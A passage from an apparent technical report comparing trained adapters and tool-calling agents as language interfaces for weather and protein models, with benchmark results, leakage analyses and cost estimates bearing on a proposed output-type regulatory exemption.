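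The gain did not put Omni-Weather clearly ahead of specialist models. In the main test its success index was 0.384, against 0.389 for EarthFormer, which only forecasts. When Omni-Weather wrote out its reasoning first, the index fell to 0.353, although the images looked more realistic. Its developers have not yet tested it on forecasts several days ahead, so its results are weak evidence of what joint training would do for a global model such as Aurora. On this evidence, a developer who trained a weather model alone and added language later would give up only a modest improvement.

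### Aurora, GraphCast and AIFS

No published system appears to use a trained adapter to connect a language model to Aurora, GraphCast or AIFS (the AI forecasting model of the European weather centre ECMWF). The possible exception is Aquilon, whose abstract doesn't name the weather models it used.

The technical pieces for adding a language interface to a weather model exist. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) finds that Aurora's internal numbers separate the seasons and reflect the vertical structure of the atmosphere, so an adapter would have meaningful information to work with. *FlowDA* (2026) adapts Aurora to estimate the current state of the atmosphere from observations by training 37 million weights, less than 3% as many as Aurora has. *EarthAlign* (2026) trains weather encoders to match text, much as CLIP does for photographs. When choosing the category description that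 best fitted the weather, its CLIP-based version was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for a CLIP baseline.

Developers may also have little reason to build such an adapter. A weather model's final output is already in degrees and metres per second, whereas a protein model's embeddings are uninterpretable to a person. A few lines of code can extract the forecast for Lagos from the map, and a language model can put the number into a sentence. Zephyrus, from the group behind Aquilon, takes this approach by having a language model write programs that use weather data and models.

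### Compute, text and scoring

Compute is no more of an obstacle for weather models than for protein or scan models. Training a 7-billion-weight model with LoRA for one pass through all of SynopticBench would take about 19 H100-hours, or $52, if each example used 700 positions. The number of texts is no longer the main problem either, because the largest weather collections contain more texts than the 250,000 SwissProt descriptions used for Prot2Text-V2.

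| Dataset or project | Source of text | Text samples | Form of the weather data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping Forecast | Official bulletins | about 1,500 | Short videos |
| WeatherQA | Forecasters' analyses | 8,511 | Sets of 20 pictures |
| CLLMate | News articles | 41,000 | Pictures |
| ClimateIQA | Templates | 254,040 | Pictures |
| MeteorPred | Official warnings | 421,363, including normal weather | Fields at 37 pressure levels |
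| SynopticBench | Forecast discussions | 1,367,041 | Pictures |

The large collections have other limits. Template questions are precise but narrow, warnings contain little more than a place, a type and a severity, and forecasters' discussions only partly match the pictures. MeteorPred is the only one of the six that keeps the data's full vertical structure.

Scoring a forecast is harder than scoring an X-ray report, where a program can check for 14 findings. Two good forecasts may describe the same front in different words and refer to different places along it. Higgins and colleagues found that the usual measures ranked the models differently. A version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on the discussions had the highest ROUGE-L score, 16.8 out of 100, and the general chat model Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest, 7.0. When another Gemini model graded the answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 41.9 and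 the fine-tuned Qwen scored 28.2.

They therefore designed a score based on whether the two texts place areas of high and low pressure in corresponding locations. For example, "a trough over Colorado" can match "low pressure over the Rockies". The score is the share of pressure systems that have a match, multiplied by a measure of how similar the balance of highs and lows is in the two texts.

On this score, the fine-tuned Qwen got 26.3 out of 100 for individual discussions, compared with 20.1 for an old discussion picked at random from the same place and month. When Higgins and colleagues combined the discussions from all the locations for each forecast, the old discussions scored 68.1, higher than every model they tested. A system can therefore do well on this combined score by learning what the weather is usually like, without reading the map.

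## Controlled experiments: what must be trained and what gets through

Most experiments that change one part of a joined system at a time use proteins. They suggest that a simple adapter is enough for a system that answers in text, and that the language model can often stay frozen. Many published scores also seem to overstate how much information gets through the adapter, because a system can score well by repeating the descriptions of similar proteins.

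### How much training is enough

Early research on photographs showed that two models can be connected with little training. In 2021, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues at DeepMind froze a language model with seven billion weights and trained only an image encoder to produce inputs for it. The combined system could answer simple questions about pictures. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues froze both the image encoder and the language model and trained only a linear projection between them. An image encoder trained without text was as good as text-trained encoders at conveying properties such as an animal's size, but worse at conveying which animal it was. LLaVA also used a single linear projection at first, but a two-layer projection later gave better results.

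Attention-based adapters have a small advantage over simple projections at best. Fei and colleagues compared Prot2Text-V2 with three versions of ProtT3, an earlier protein system, on ProtT3's data. ProtT3 scored 44.6 on BLEU-4 with a simple projection and 46.8 with an attention adapter. It reached 51.5 when its developers first trained the attention adapter to match proteins with their descriptions, so this matching stage added more than the change of adapter did. Prot2Text-V2, which has a two-layer projection and its own matching stage, scored 57.3, though it also uses a newer language model.

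The matching stage also helped Prot2Text-V2, whose score on its main test fell from 43.3 to 39.0 without it. Fei and colleagues also tried using attention to combine ESM2 with a second encoder for the protein's three-dimensional structure. That design scored only 31.8, so the additions made the system worse overall.

#### Freezing the language model

In most of the systems described so far, the developers trained the language model, at least with LoRA. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) kept it frozen throughout in *EvoLlama*, which joins the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 to two protein encoders, a 650-million-weight ESM2 for sequence and ProteinMPNN for structure. A separate projection converts each encoder's output, and the system adds the two results at each amino acid. The team trained the projections and the encoders, which hold 690 million of the system's 8.8 billion weights.

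EvoLlama scored 52 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, averaged over four kinds of question in Mol-Instructions, a public set of questions about proteins and other molecules. A version of Llama 2 with all seven billion weights trained on the full set scored 46, so freezing the language model doesn't rule out a competitive score. But the comparison is weak evidence about how much the encoders help, because the two systems use different generations of Llama. In *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on amino-acid letters alone and got 54.

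The usual first stage, which trains only the projections, turned out to be optional. In a shorter training run, EvoLlama scored 48 without this stage and 34 with it. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that the score dropped because the protein structures in the first stage came from one prediction program, AlphaFold 2, and those in the second stage from another, ESMFold. The experiment shows that a developer can skip the stage, but not that the stage is harmful in general.

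Training the projections alone was not enough. After only the first stage, EvoLlama scored 14 on the same questions, about what Llama 2 scored after fine-tuning on the protein questions alone. The first stage used descriptions in a fixed format, so the system had no practice at answering other kinds of question. LLaVA-Med had the same problem after its first stage.

There is less evidence comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. In the Met Office's shipping forecast project, full fine-tuning scored six points higher than LoRA but took at least 12 times as much training time, so a developer on a small budget would probably use LoRA.

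Few experiments vary only the amount of paired data. Evolla's average score rose with each of four larger datasets. In the EvoLlama comparison, Llama 2 scored 14 after training on the protein questions and 46 after training on all of Mol-Instructions, which also covers small molecules and biomedical text. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute the higher score to the additional data. The gap is so large that differences in training settings may explain part of it, especially since EvoLlama did well without the small-molecule data.

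Adapters can also be small in the other direction, from text to proteins. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) uses two frozen language models from the Qwen3 family to turn a written description into one embedding for the whole description and one for each token. Separate two-layer projections convert the two kinds of embedding for the protein model. The projection for the whole description has matrices of 4,096 × 1,024 and 1,024 × 256, and the projection for the tokens has matrices of 4,096 × 1,024 and 1,024 × 768. The two projections have about 9.4 million weights in total, roughly a third as many as the adapter in Prot2Text-V2.

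### Copying the answer from a similar protein

Related proteins often have the same function, so biologists have long identified new proteins by searching a database for similar sequences. This gives a simple test of a joined system. If it has learned more than which proteins resemble each other, it should do better than a program that copies the description of the most similar training protein.

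Wu and colleagues ran this test, and copying performed better. They searched for the most similar protein in two ways, by comparing sequences and by comparing ESM2's embeddings of them.

| Method | Input to the method | Average ROUGE-L on Mol-Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from the most similar sequence | Amino-acid letters | 66.7 |
| Copy from the closest embedding | ESM2 embeddings | 66.0 |
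| FAPM, 10 billion weights | Encoder and attention adapter | 63.4 |
| BioT5+, 252 million weights | Amino-acid letters | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Amino-acid letters | 54.2 |
| EvoLlama, 8.8 billion weights | Encoders and projections | 52.0 |

The second row is the most informative about the adapter. Judging by the score, ESM2's embeddings contain enough information to find a protein with a suitable description about two times out of three, using a simple look-up that needs no training. EvoLlama receives embeddings from the same family of encoder, along with structural information, but scores 14 points lower. On this test, putting a language model after the encoder gave a worse result than the look-up.

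Copying did even better on other public question sets. It averaged 88.2 on UniProtQA, compared with 62.0 for BioMedGPT, which has 10 billion weights and an attention adapter. Copying also takes almost no computing power, since the search program can make 100 million comparisons in a minute on one ordinary processor.

However, the method has a serious weakness. The program must be told in advance what kind of answer the user wants, whereas a language interface is useful partly because it can interpret the question. When Wu and colleagues mixed the descriptions for all four kinds of question in one database, the score for general descriptions fell from 76.0 to 25.4, because the program often found the right protein but copied the answer to a different question about it.

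#### How templates and near-duplicates inflate scores

Copying does so well partly because many test proteins have a near-duplicate in the training data. Wu and colleagues measured this leakage as the share of test proteins whose most similar training protein has the correct answer. That share exceeded 50% for most tasks and 95% in the worst cases.

The same problem affects systems that predict structures. Liu and colleagues tested BioMatrix, a language model that writes protein structures as tokens, for comparison with Calpha. BioMatrix scored 0.96 out of 1 on the 15 test proteins whose exact sequences appear in its public training data, and 0.28 on the other 185.

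Standard answer formats also inflate scores, as Protein2Text's developers showed with a blank template. Suppose the database answer is a sentence of the form "our predictive algorithms suggest the presence of", followed by the name of a protein part called an ABC transporter domain. Wu and colleagues scored two replies to this example:

- A reply with a different opening and the correct domain got 0.27 out of 1 on ROUGE-L.
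- A reply with the database's opening and the wrong domains got 0.83.

ROUGE-L counts every word equally, and most of the words belong to the opening.

To fix this, Wu and colleagues designed Entity-BLEU. A program extracts the biological terms from each answer, using a list drawn from several databases, then calculates the BLEU score on those terms alone, so the surrounding wording doesn't affect the score.

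In *PQA*, Carrami and Sharifzadeh similarly criticize earlier question sets as biased and noisy. They responded by creating Pika, which has less biased protein questions and a scoring method based on biochemistry.

### Proteins unlike the training set

Wu and colleagues also built a harder test, Prot-Inst-OOD. They grouped similar proteins and assigned whole groups to training or testing. They then compared each test protein with its closest match in the training data, and moved the test protein to the training set if the two had the same answer.

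Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Biological Workflows for Robust Protein-Text Question Answering*, compared models on the ordinary and hard tests. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on amino-acid letters without an encoder. Entity-BLEU here counts single terms and pairs of terms.

| Question | Entity-BLEU, ordinary test | Entity-BLEU, hard test | ROUGE-L, ordinary test | ROUGE-L, hard test |
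|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 49.2 | 0.4 | 59.5 | 31.1 |
| Function | 43.1 | 6.3 | 52.8 | 41.5 |
| Chemical reaction | 60.8 | 0.5 | 64.8 | 43.0 |
| Domains | 64.9 | 2.6 | 52.0 | 42.8 |

On the hard test, the model still writes answers in the correct format but gets almost none of the biology right. The ROUGE-L score hardly reflects this. On questions about domains, ROUGE-L falls by less than a fifth, while Entity-BLEU falls by 96%.

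Protein2Text, which has an encoder, did better on the hard test, with Entity-BLEU scores between 9 and 26, but the printed figures look unreliable. The stricter version of the score, which also counts runs of three and four terms, would normally be lower than the looser version, but it is higher for all four kinds of question. If the figures are correct, they are good evidence that an encoder helps with unfamiliar proteins.

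The hard test is also more difficult than ordinary use. Wu and colleagues removed every protein whose closest match gives the right answer, leaving only those whose closest match is misleading. A biologist with a new protein would often have a helpful match. The test proteins are not especially unusual, since they share an average of about 60% of their sequence with training proteins.

#### Search combined with a language model

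The best results on the hard test come from systems that search first and then give what they find to a language model. Wu and colleagues retrieved the descriptions of several similar proteins, labelled each with a confidence level, and put them in a prompt for GPT-4.1. The model's Entity-BLEU scores rose from almost zero to between 21 and 47 without further training. *ProtQueSt* improves the search step by taking the user's question into account, and scored 48.8 overall, 37% higher than the earlier method.

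Wu and colleagues' search method also matches Prot2Text-V2, a trained retrofit, on the test set that Fei and colleagues used. The search method scored 47.9 on BLEU-2, compared with 46.7 for Prot2Text-V2, and both scored 55.4 on ROUGE-L. The search method may have had access to descriptions that were not in Prot2Text-V2's training data, but a developer building a working product would have access to them too.

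*Protein as a Second Language for LLMs* (2025) reports that giving frozen language models a few well-chosen example proteins with descriptions raised their ROUGE-L scores by an average of 7%. The fine-tuned protein model ProLLaMA did no better than the frozen models with examples. But examples also show a model the expected format, and matching that format raises ROUGE-L scores, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with biology.

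Database search reveals little about a protein that has only distant relatives in the database. Ding and colleagues searched SwissProt and used a small classifier to discard database fields that didn't fit the question. Their system scored about 70 on questions about chemical reactions in the hard test. When they removed every database protein that shared more than 40% of its sequence with the test protein, the score fell to 3.5, and the score for plain search fell to 0.02.

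An encoder should be most useful for these proteins, and there is some evidence that it is. Fei and colleagues compared Prot2Text-V2 with copying from the closest match found by BLAST, a standard search program. BLAST did better when the match's similarity was above about 55%, and Prot2Text-V2 did better when it was below about 50%. Prot2Text-V2 had therefore learned something that copying misses, even though its descriptions of unfamiliar proteins are unreliable.

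### Removing the encoder

Training the same system without the encoder measures more directly what gets through the adapter. When Fei and colleagues put the amino-acid letters into the prompt as ordinary text, the BLEU-4 score was 21.4. With ESM2 and a projection, but without the matching stage, it was 39.0. Their test set contains no close relatives of the training proteins, so near-duplicates can't explain the gain.

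Removing EvoLlama's sequence encoder, ESM2, lowered its ROUGE-L score from 48 to 42, while removing its structure encoder, ProteinMPNN, lowered it only to 47. Replacing ProteinMPNN with another structure encoder, GearNet, lowered the score to 32, far below the 47 achieved with ESM2 alone, so a badly matched encoder can obscure information from a good one.

The best test in the EvoLlama study avoids written descriptions. PEER is a set of classification tasks, such as whether a protein dissolves in water and where in the cell it is found. Its designers kept training proteins that closely resemble the test proteins out of the set. A program can mark each answer simply as right or wrong, so a fluent sentence earns nothing. Liu, Sun and colleagues compared three models on six tasks:

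- Llama 3, fine-tuned on amino-acid letters, averaged 57.9%.
- EvoLlama averaged 64.4%.
- ESM2 with a simple classifier in place of a language model averaged 67.1%.

EvoLlama closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between the language model and the encoder. This is good evidence that much of the encoder's information reaches the answers, although EvoLlama also had a structure encoder and the team trained both encoders further. The remaining gap shows that the interface lost some accuracy compared with using the encoder directly.

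The loss varied by task. Accuracy at predicting a protein's location in the cell rose from 51% for Llama to 73% for EvoLlama, compared with 78% for ESM-1b (an older version of ESM2) with a classifier. Accuracy at assigning a protein to one of 1,195 overall shapes rose only from 9% to 11%, compared with 28% for ESM-1b. EvoLlama had to identify each shape by an arbitrary number from 0 to 1,194, and a language model's knowledge of words doesn't help with that. This may be why so little of the encoder's information got through.

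Multiple-choice questions show a similar result. *ProtRLSearch* (2026) describes a language model that searches for information about proteins and also takes a protein as input. The model answered 72.5% of the hardest protein questions correctly with the protein input, and still answered 55.4% correctly without it. Removing the protein made little difference on general biomedical questions. Without this comparison, a reader would have attributed the whole 72.5% to reading proteins.

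Retraining a system without its encoder doesn't show how much the finished system relied on the encoder's input, because the language model can learn to compensate for the missing input. A better test is to swap the input of the finished system, as the chest CT team did with another patient's scan. The same test would be easy to run on a protein system and would catch a retrofitted system that writes fluently but ignores its encoder's output.

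### Calpha: a chat model that produces structures

All these experiments concern text about proteins. Calpha tests the opposite direction, in which a chat model has to supply the information for a scientific output. Liu and colleagues trained it in two stages.

In stage 1, they trained all nine billion weights of Qwen, along with the ESM2 adapter and a small folding model with 100 million weights. The training data came to two billion tokens. Three quarters of the language data consisted of protein tasks, such as filling in missing amino acids, and the rest was general text and reasoning. By the 6*PD* rule, this took

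6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which is slightly less than Prot2Text-V2 needed. At 40% of peak speed it would take 76 H100-hours and cost about $210. At the lowest efficiency among the protein projects, it would cost about $3,300.

In stage 2, they replaced the small folding model with a version of SimpleFold that has 2.86 billion weights. They froze everything except the 8.4-million-weight module that connects Qwen to SimpleFold. This stage took about 11 hours on eight H200s, or 88 chip-hours, and cost about $240.

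#### Accuracy of the structures

Liu and colleagues scored the structures with the TM-score, a standard measure of how closely two protein structures match. A program lays the predicted chain over the real one and measures the distance *dᵢ* between the two positions of each amino acid. For a chain of *L* amino acids, the score is

TM = (1/*L*) Σ 1 / (1 + (*dᵢ*/*d*₀)²)

where *d*₀ = 1.24 ∛(*L* − 15) − 1.8, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). An amino acid in exactly the right place contributes 1 to the sum, and one that is *d*₀ away contributes a half. For a chain of 200, *d*₀ is about 5.3 ångströms. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a score above 0.5 usually means that the overall shape is right. Random chains scored about 0.14 in these tests.

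The direct baseline in the table sends ESM2's embeddings straight to SimpleFold, with no language model in between.

| Test set | Proteins or parts of proteins | Calpha | Direct baseline | Copying the most similar known structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoldBench | 334 | 0.808 | 0.822 | 0.547 |
| CASP16, from a prediction contest | 155 | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.469 |
| Structures published in early 2025 | 200 | 0.900 | 0.917 | 0.844 |

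The highest score, on FoldBench, is the least impressive because 184 of the 200 proteins in that set have a known relative, and copying alone scores 0.844. The team also used FoldBench to make design decisions, so the score may be slightly inflated. CASP16 is the hardest of the three sets, and the language model reduced accuracy the most there.

Nearly all of the loss comes from long chains. For proteins of 100 to 299 amino acids, the difference between Calpha and the baseline was too small to distinguish from chance on any set. For proteins of 300 to 600, Calpha scored 0.044 lower than the baseline on FoldBench, 0.160 lower on CASP16 and 0.025 lower on the third set. It beat the baseline on only one of the 34 long entries in CASP16.

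#### How fair the comparison is

Liu and colleagues warn that the two systems differ in more than the presence of Qwen. They trained all of SimpleFold's weights in the baseline but only the connecting module in Calpha. They also trained Calpha for 30,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the baseline. Calpha's last 10,000 steps used fragments of up to 512 amino acids, while the baseline's fragments had at most 256.

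The last two differences should have favoured Calpha, especially on long chains, so they can't easily explain its lower scores. The difference in trained weights probably favoured Calpha too. The published version of SimpleFold, without further training, scored 0.842, 0.704 and 0.938, higher than the retrained baseline on every set. Calpha scored between 0.03 and 0.07 lower than that version. An earlier experiment gave both systems the same 10,000 training steps and trained SimpleFold in both, and Calpha scored 0.031 lower on FoldBench. Going through the language model therefore seems to lower scores slightly, although Liu and colleagues trained each version only once and can't say how much the scores vary between runs.

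#### Where the folding ability comes from

Another set of experiments used the small folding model and changed only what it received. All the scores are for FoldBench.

| Information given to the folding model | TM-score |
|---|---|
| Amino-acid letters | 0.346 |
| Qwen's internal numbers, before protein training | 0.347 |
| Qwen's internal numbers, after protein training and with ESM2 as input | 0.712 |
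| ESM2 embeddings directly | 0.789 |

An ordinary chat model added nothing to the bare letters. After training, Qwen passed on most of the useful information, but less than ESM2 provides on its own. The third row combines protein training with ESM2 input, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In another test, Liu and colleagues fed ESM2's embeddings into a Qwen without protein training and connected it to the large version of SimpleFold. This setup scored 0.476, so a frozen chat model can carry some specialist information through its layers, but far less than a trained one.

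The folding model's own training was just as important. Starting with random weights instead of SimpleFold's published ones gave a score of 0.270 at the point in training where the normal version had reached 0.672. Calpha's ability to fold proteins comes mostly from the two specialist models. The new training taught Qwen when to use that ability and how to pass the necessary information from one specialist to the other.

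The final system was also close to the limit of what this design could achieve. Starting from a version with a frozen SimpleFold, Liu and colleagues changed one setting at a time:

- Training the connecting module for twice as long changed the score by 0.0001.
- Doubling the size of the module lowered it by 0.003.
- Unfreezing Qwen lowered it by 0.002.
- Unfreezing SimpleFold lowered it by 0.016.
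- Using longer protein fragments in training raised it by 0.006.

The results support freezing both large models in the last stage. They don't show that a developer could skip stage 1, because Qwen had already completed its protein training. Answering questions in text seems to need less training than producing structures. EvoLlama worked with a language model that had never been trained on proteins, while the same approach in Calpha gave poor structures.

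### Effects on general ability

Protein training made Qwen worse at other subjects. Its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 70.3% on 350 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The trained model still answered in the expected format, so the drop wasn't just a failure to follow instructions. When Liu and colleagues reduced the share of general text in training from 25% to 15%, accuracy fell by another five points and folding didn't improve.

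A developer can avoid this loss by freezing the language model and training only the adapter and encoder. The system then answers any question that doesn't include a protein exactly as it did before. With LoRA, the developer can get a similar result by switching off the added matrices for ordinary conversation.

Freezing also rules out any gain on such questions. A system like EvoLlama can't become better at mathematics or planning in general, however much its encoder has learned, because no protein information enters the calculation when the user asks about something else. These designs can therefore test whether a joined system is better at questions about proteins, but not whether scientific training makes a language model more capable overall.

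Calpha could have shown such a gain, since stage 1 changed all of Qwen's weights, but it showed a loss instead. This is weak evidence about larger projects. Liu and colleagues tested one model on one set of questions, and they had no comparison model trained for the same time on general text alone, so further training on any different mixture of data may have caused some of the loss. ESM2, with three billion weights, is also much smaller than the scientific models that a compute limit might otherwise apply to.

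#### Does language training help with science?

There is better evidence that skills transfer from language to science. In *Speaking the Language of Science*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce proteins, small molecules and materials in a special notation. Their system, LOGOS, writes no English in these tasks. In a preliminary experiment with a 600-million-weight Qwen3, they varied which parts of the model started with weights from language training and which started with random weights.

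They then asked each version to design molecules that would attach to a given site on a protein. Vina, a program that estimates how strongly molecules attach, scored the results. Lower scores are better.

| Parts that kept their language training | Vina score |
|---|---|
| None | −6.91 |
| Token embeddings only | −6.78 |
| Token embeddings and main layers | −7.21 |
| The whole model | −7.43 |

The main layers provided most of the benefit, and the embeddings of individual words provided none on their own. Li and colleagues conclude that general skills in handling sequences, such as tracking connections between distant items, carry over from text to molecules. The improvement of 0.52 is large for this study, since the finished LOGOS improved by only 0.12 between its 1-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight versions. But the experiment covered a single task, and Vina's scores are estimates that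 no laboratory has confirmed.

When Li and colleagues mixed more ordinary text into the scientific training to preserve the model's language skills, the designed molecules got worse at all three model sizes they tried, up to three billion weights. They think the two kinds of knowledge compete for space in a small model. Calpha's results only partly agree. Qwen did lose general knowledge, but cutting the share of general text did not improve folding.

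The finding matters for an exemption based on output type because it gives developers a reason to start a scientific model from a language model's weights. LOGOS was trained on about 45 billion tokens, which for the 8-billion-weight version comes to about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or $4,100 at 40% of peak speed. The resulting model produces molecules, but most of the compute used to train its weights went into learning language.

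The experiment doesn't test whether attaching a large scientific model improves a language model's general reasoning, which is the kind of transfer that would worry a regulator. To test that, a team would have to train copies of one language model for the same time, some with a scientific model attached and some with a random or scrambled one. It would then compare the copies on tasks unrelated to the science, and repeat the comparison with larger scientific models to see whether any gain grows.

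## Interfaces that need no training: language models that call the scientific model

Tool calling is the cheapest way to give a scientific model a language interface. It leaves both the scientific model and the language model unchanged, and needs no paired data or training compute. Developers use the term "agent" for a language model that runs programs and acts on the results.

### One request through Zephyrus

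Zephyrus, which Varambally and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is an agent for weather science. Its language model can use five tools:

- an index of past global weather from ERA5
- a geolocator, which converts place names into areas of the map grid and back
- Stormer, a neural weather model that forecasts from any starting state
- a physics-based climate simulator
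- a store of historical averages and extremes

Suppose a user asks how warm it will be in Lagos in 48 hours. Zephyrus handles the request in four steps:

1. A fixed prompt gives the language model the question, along with instructions for each tool, the names and units of the weather variables, and the layout of the grid.
2. The language model writes a short Python function. The function finds Lagos with the geolocator, runs Stormer for eight six-hour steps and picks out the temperature.
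3. A server runs the function. Stormer takes in maps and produces maps, and the function reads one number from the last map.
4. The server returns that number, or an error message, as text. The language model then either writes more code or answers the user. It has at most 20 rounds.

Stormer receives no English, and the language model receives no maps. On questions of this type, GPT-5.2 had a median error of 0.05 standard deviations of the variable asked about when it used tools, and 0.66 when it did not.

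### Scores and failures

Varambally and colleagues tested five language models on 2,230 questions of 49 types. The models answered 13% to 18% correctly without tools and 44% to 61% as agents. A simpler version of Zephyrus that returns the output of the first program to run without an error did about as well as the full version.

| Difficulty | Questions | Typical task | Correct, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
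| Easy | 793 | Find the hottest continent in a set of maps | 76% to 91% |
| Medium | 472 | Forecast a value at a given place | 49% to 64% |
| Hard | 965 | Predict disasters or write a forecast report | 14% to 38% |

GPT-5.2 had more trouble choosing what to look for than writing code that ran. Its code produced at least one error on 7.6% of the questions, and it corrected every error using the error messages.

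One hard question was whether extreme weather would develop somewhere in the world within 42 hours of a date in December 2003. GPT-5.2 ran Stormer and searched each forecast map for the lowest pressure and the strongest wind. The pressure was low enough to meet its limits for a storm, but the wind was too weak. GPT-5.2 loosened the limits and again found nothing, because the strongest wind and the lowest pressure did not occur at the same time. It then compared the lowest pressure with historical records for that spot, and its program reported a storm in the North Pacific. Since the storm touched no land, GPT-5.2 checked a few nearby coastlines and answered that Alaska and eastern Russia were at risk. The real storm affected more than 15 US states. The program had not examined it because its pressure was never the lowest on the globe.

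A better weather model would not have fixed this. In another test, Varambally and colleagues replaced Stormer's forecasts with the actual future weather. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 83.2% on medium questions but did not improve on hard ones (37.8% before and 34.7% after). The hard questions depend on interpreting the weather, which the language model has to do.

The agents also wrote weak reports. The best agent scored 0.27 out of 1 for agreement with official reports, and every model failed at global outlooks for the next three months. Stronger language models are now available, so the scores probably understate what an agent can do today. Newer designs also address the problem directly. *SIREN* (2026) describes HVR-Met, which repeatedly checks unusual signals and revises its plan.

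### Proteins and medical scans

In biology, Seo, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *VibeProteinBench*, gave five general language models the same protein tasks with and without specialist tools. Programs checked the answers, with no laboratory tests. Tools raised the pass rate of every model on all three kinds of task. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro were:

| Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
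| Answer questions about a protein from its sequence | 73.8% | 84.8% |
| Improve an existing protein | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Design a new protein | 11.4% | 23.8% |

The agents often used the tools badly. An AI review of their logs found that in 55% of the runs, they submitted a protein without checking its structure. But the design tasks are also hard for specialist software. BoltzGen, a model built to design proteins that attach to a given target, passed only 36.7% of the questions that asked for such proteins.

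Medical agents work the same way. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes MedRAX, in which a language model calls separate chest X-ray programs to detect, locate and compare findings.

### The cost of a wrapper

The developer mainly has to write a wrapper, which is code that presents the scientific model as a set of functions with documented inputs and outputs. *Paper2Agent* (Miao, Davis and colleagues, 2025) automated this work with a coding agent. In about three hours on a laptop, with no human help, the agent produced 22 working tools for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA.

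Miao and colleagues then asked for specific AlphaGenome predictions in plain English and compared the answers with manual runs. An agent with the new tools correctly answered all 15 questions from the AlphaGenome tutorial and all 15 new ones. Claude with only the AlphaGenome source code got 9 of the tutorial questions and 12 of the new ones right. The question sets are small, and they test whether the agent runs the model correctly, not whether the model's predictions are true.

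Some scientific software takes more work to connect to a language model. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) connected language models to Rosetta, a physics-based design program with an unusual scripting format. In one case, the language model wrote a script that was meant to limit the amino acid proline but rewarded it instead. Longer instructions helped only slightly. The team solved the problem by creating a simpler format and a program to translate it. The finished agent was competitive with specialist neural networks and scientists' own scripts.

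Most neural networks take simpler inputs than Rosetta, often just a string of letters or a grid of numbers. An engineer might need between a day and two weeks to write and test a wrapper for one, which would cost $800 to $8,000 at $100 an hour. A coding agent could reduce the engineer's work to a few hours of checking.

After that, the cost is for inference, the computing needed to answer each question. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tokens of instructions and writes 3,000 tokens per round, with 1.4 rounds per question, the average for GPT-5.2 in Zephyrus. At the November 2026 prices for gpt-oss-120b used earlier, a question would cost about 0.4 cents. A language model 50 times as expensive would raise that to about 20 cents. Running the scientific model costs extra. A five-day run of Zephyrus's climate simulator takes about 25 seconds on an A100, which would cost about 2 cents at the H100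 rental price.

The $35 spent on the small retrofit's training run would therefore cover the language model's share of the cost of answering about 8,000 questions. Adapters are cheaper to run at very large volumes, because a protein question in that budget takes up only 500 positions.

Tool calling also works without access to the weights. The wrapper connects to AlphaGenome with an access key, as users of its software do. For a model available only as an online service, like the larger versions of ESM3, any customer could add a language interface this way, even if the service doesn't provide embeddings.

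### What a tool call leaves out

A tool returns only the outputs its interface offers. For a protein of 350 amino acids, ESM2 produces about 900,000 internal numbers, while a tool built on it might return a single label and a confidence score. In *AI Mindmeld*, Golkar, Kovalic and Ho (2026) argue that this is a severe bottleneck, because embeddings can include information that a language model would have no basis for requesting. The missed storm in the Zephyrus example is a failure of this kind, although there the information was in the output maps.

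Golkar and colleagues instead trained small connectors that write embeddings from six protein and molecule models directly into the layers of frozen language models. The connectors conveyed useful information, and the language models could combine some of it without joint training. But the language models sometimes described a protein's embedding as a familiar word, and all three were less accurate on protein properties when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. So current language models make only partial use of the wider channel.

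For many requests, the narrow channel of a tool call is enough. Someone who wants a temperature or a folded structure wants the scientific model's normal output, which the call delivers without loss. Calpha, which sends the protein through a language model, scored 0.808 on FoldBench. Liu and colleagues measured 0.869 for ESMFold, an ordinary folding program that an agent could call. For weather, the review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds that no language-model agent matches specialist models at numerical prediction, and that agents should get credit for better workflows, not better forecasts.

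Besides printing a label, a tool can use embeddings internally or return images. The look-up that outscored EvoLlama used ESM2 embeddings to find a protein's closest match. *TAMA* (2025) compared agents that analyse step-by-step activities, and three of four language models did better when tools returned images instead of captions.

The difference matters more when the user wants to influence how the scientific model produces its result. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 researched 20 target proteins and wrote 200 specifications per target for each of several design models. A separate program then gave each design a confidence score for attaching to its target, where higher is better.

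| Design model | Score without Claude | Score with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion3 | 0.251 | 0.237 |
| BoltzGen | 0.376 | 0.359 |
| Prompteina | not tested | 0.455 |

RFdiffusion3 and BoltzGen accept only certain structured inputs, so Claude could not give them much of what it had worked out about a target, whereas Prompteina accepts English. When the researchers let Claude specify only the protein's overall fold, Prompteina's score dropped to 0.362. Adding the general shape barely changed the score, and adding the size and chemistry of the contact surface produced nearly all of the gain. In a laboratory test, nine of 89 Prompteina designs attached to a protein for which no designed binders had previously been reported.

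Prompteina's developers built its interface by training an existing design model on 52.4 million generated captions for 1.8 million structures. An agent still calls the resulting model as a tool, so a developer can combine the two methods, using training where the standard inputs are too narrow and tool calls for everything else.

### Consequences for the exemption

Tool calling provides most of the benefit of a language interface when a scientific model's normal outputs already answer the user's question. A rule about what the scientific model produces doesn't affect that interface. Stormer produces weather maps whether a meteorologist or an agent runs it, so it would meet an exemption based on output type. Prompteina would too, because it produces only proteins even though it follows written instructions.

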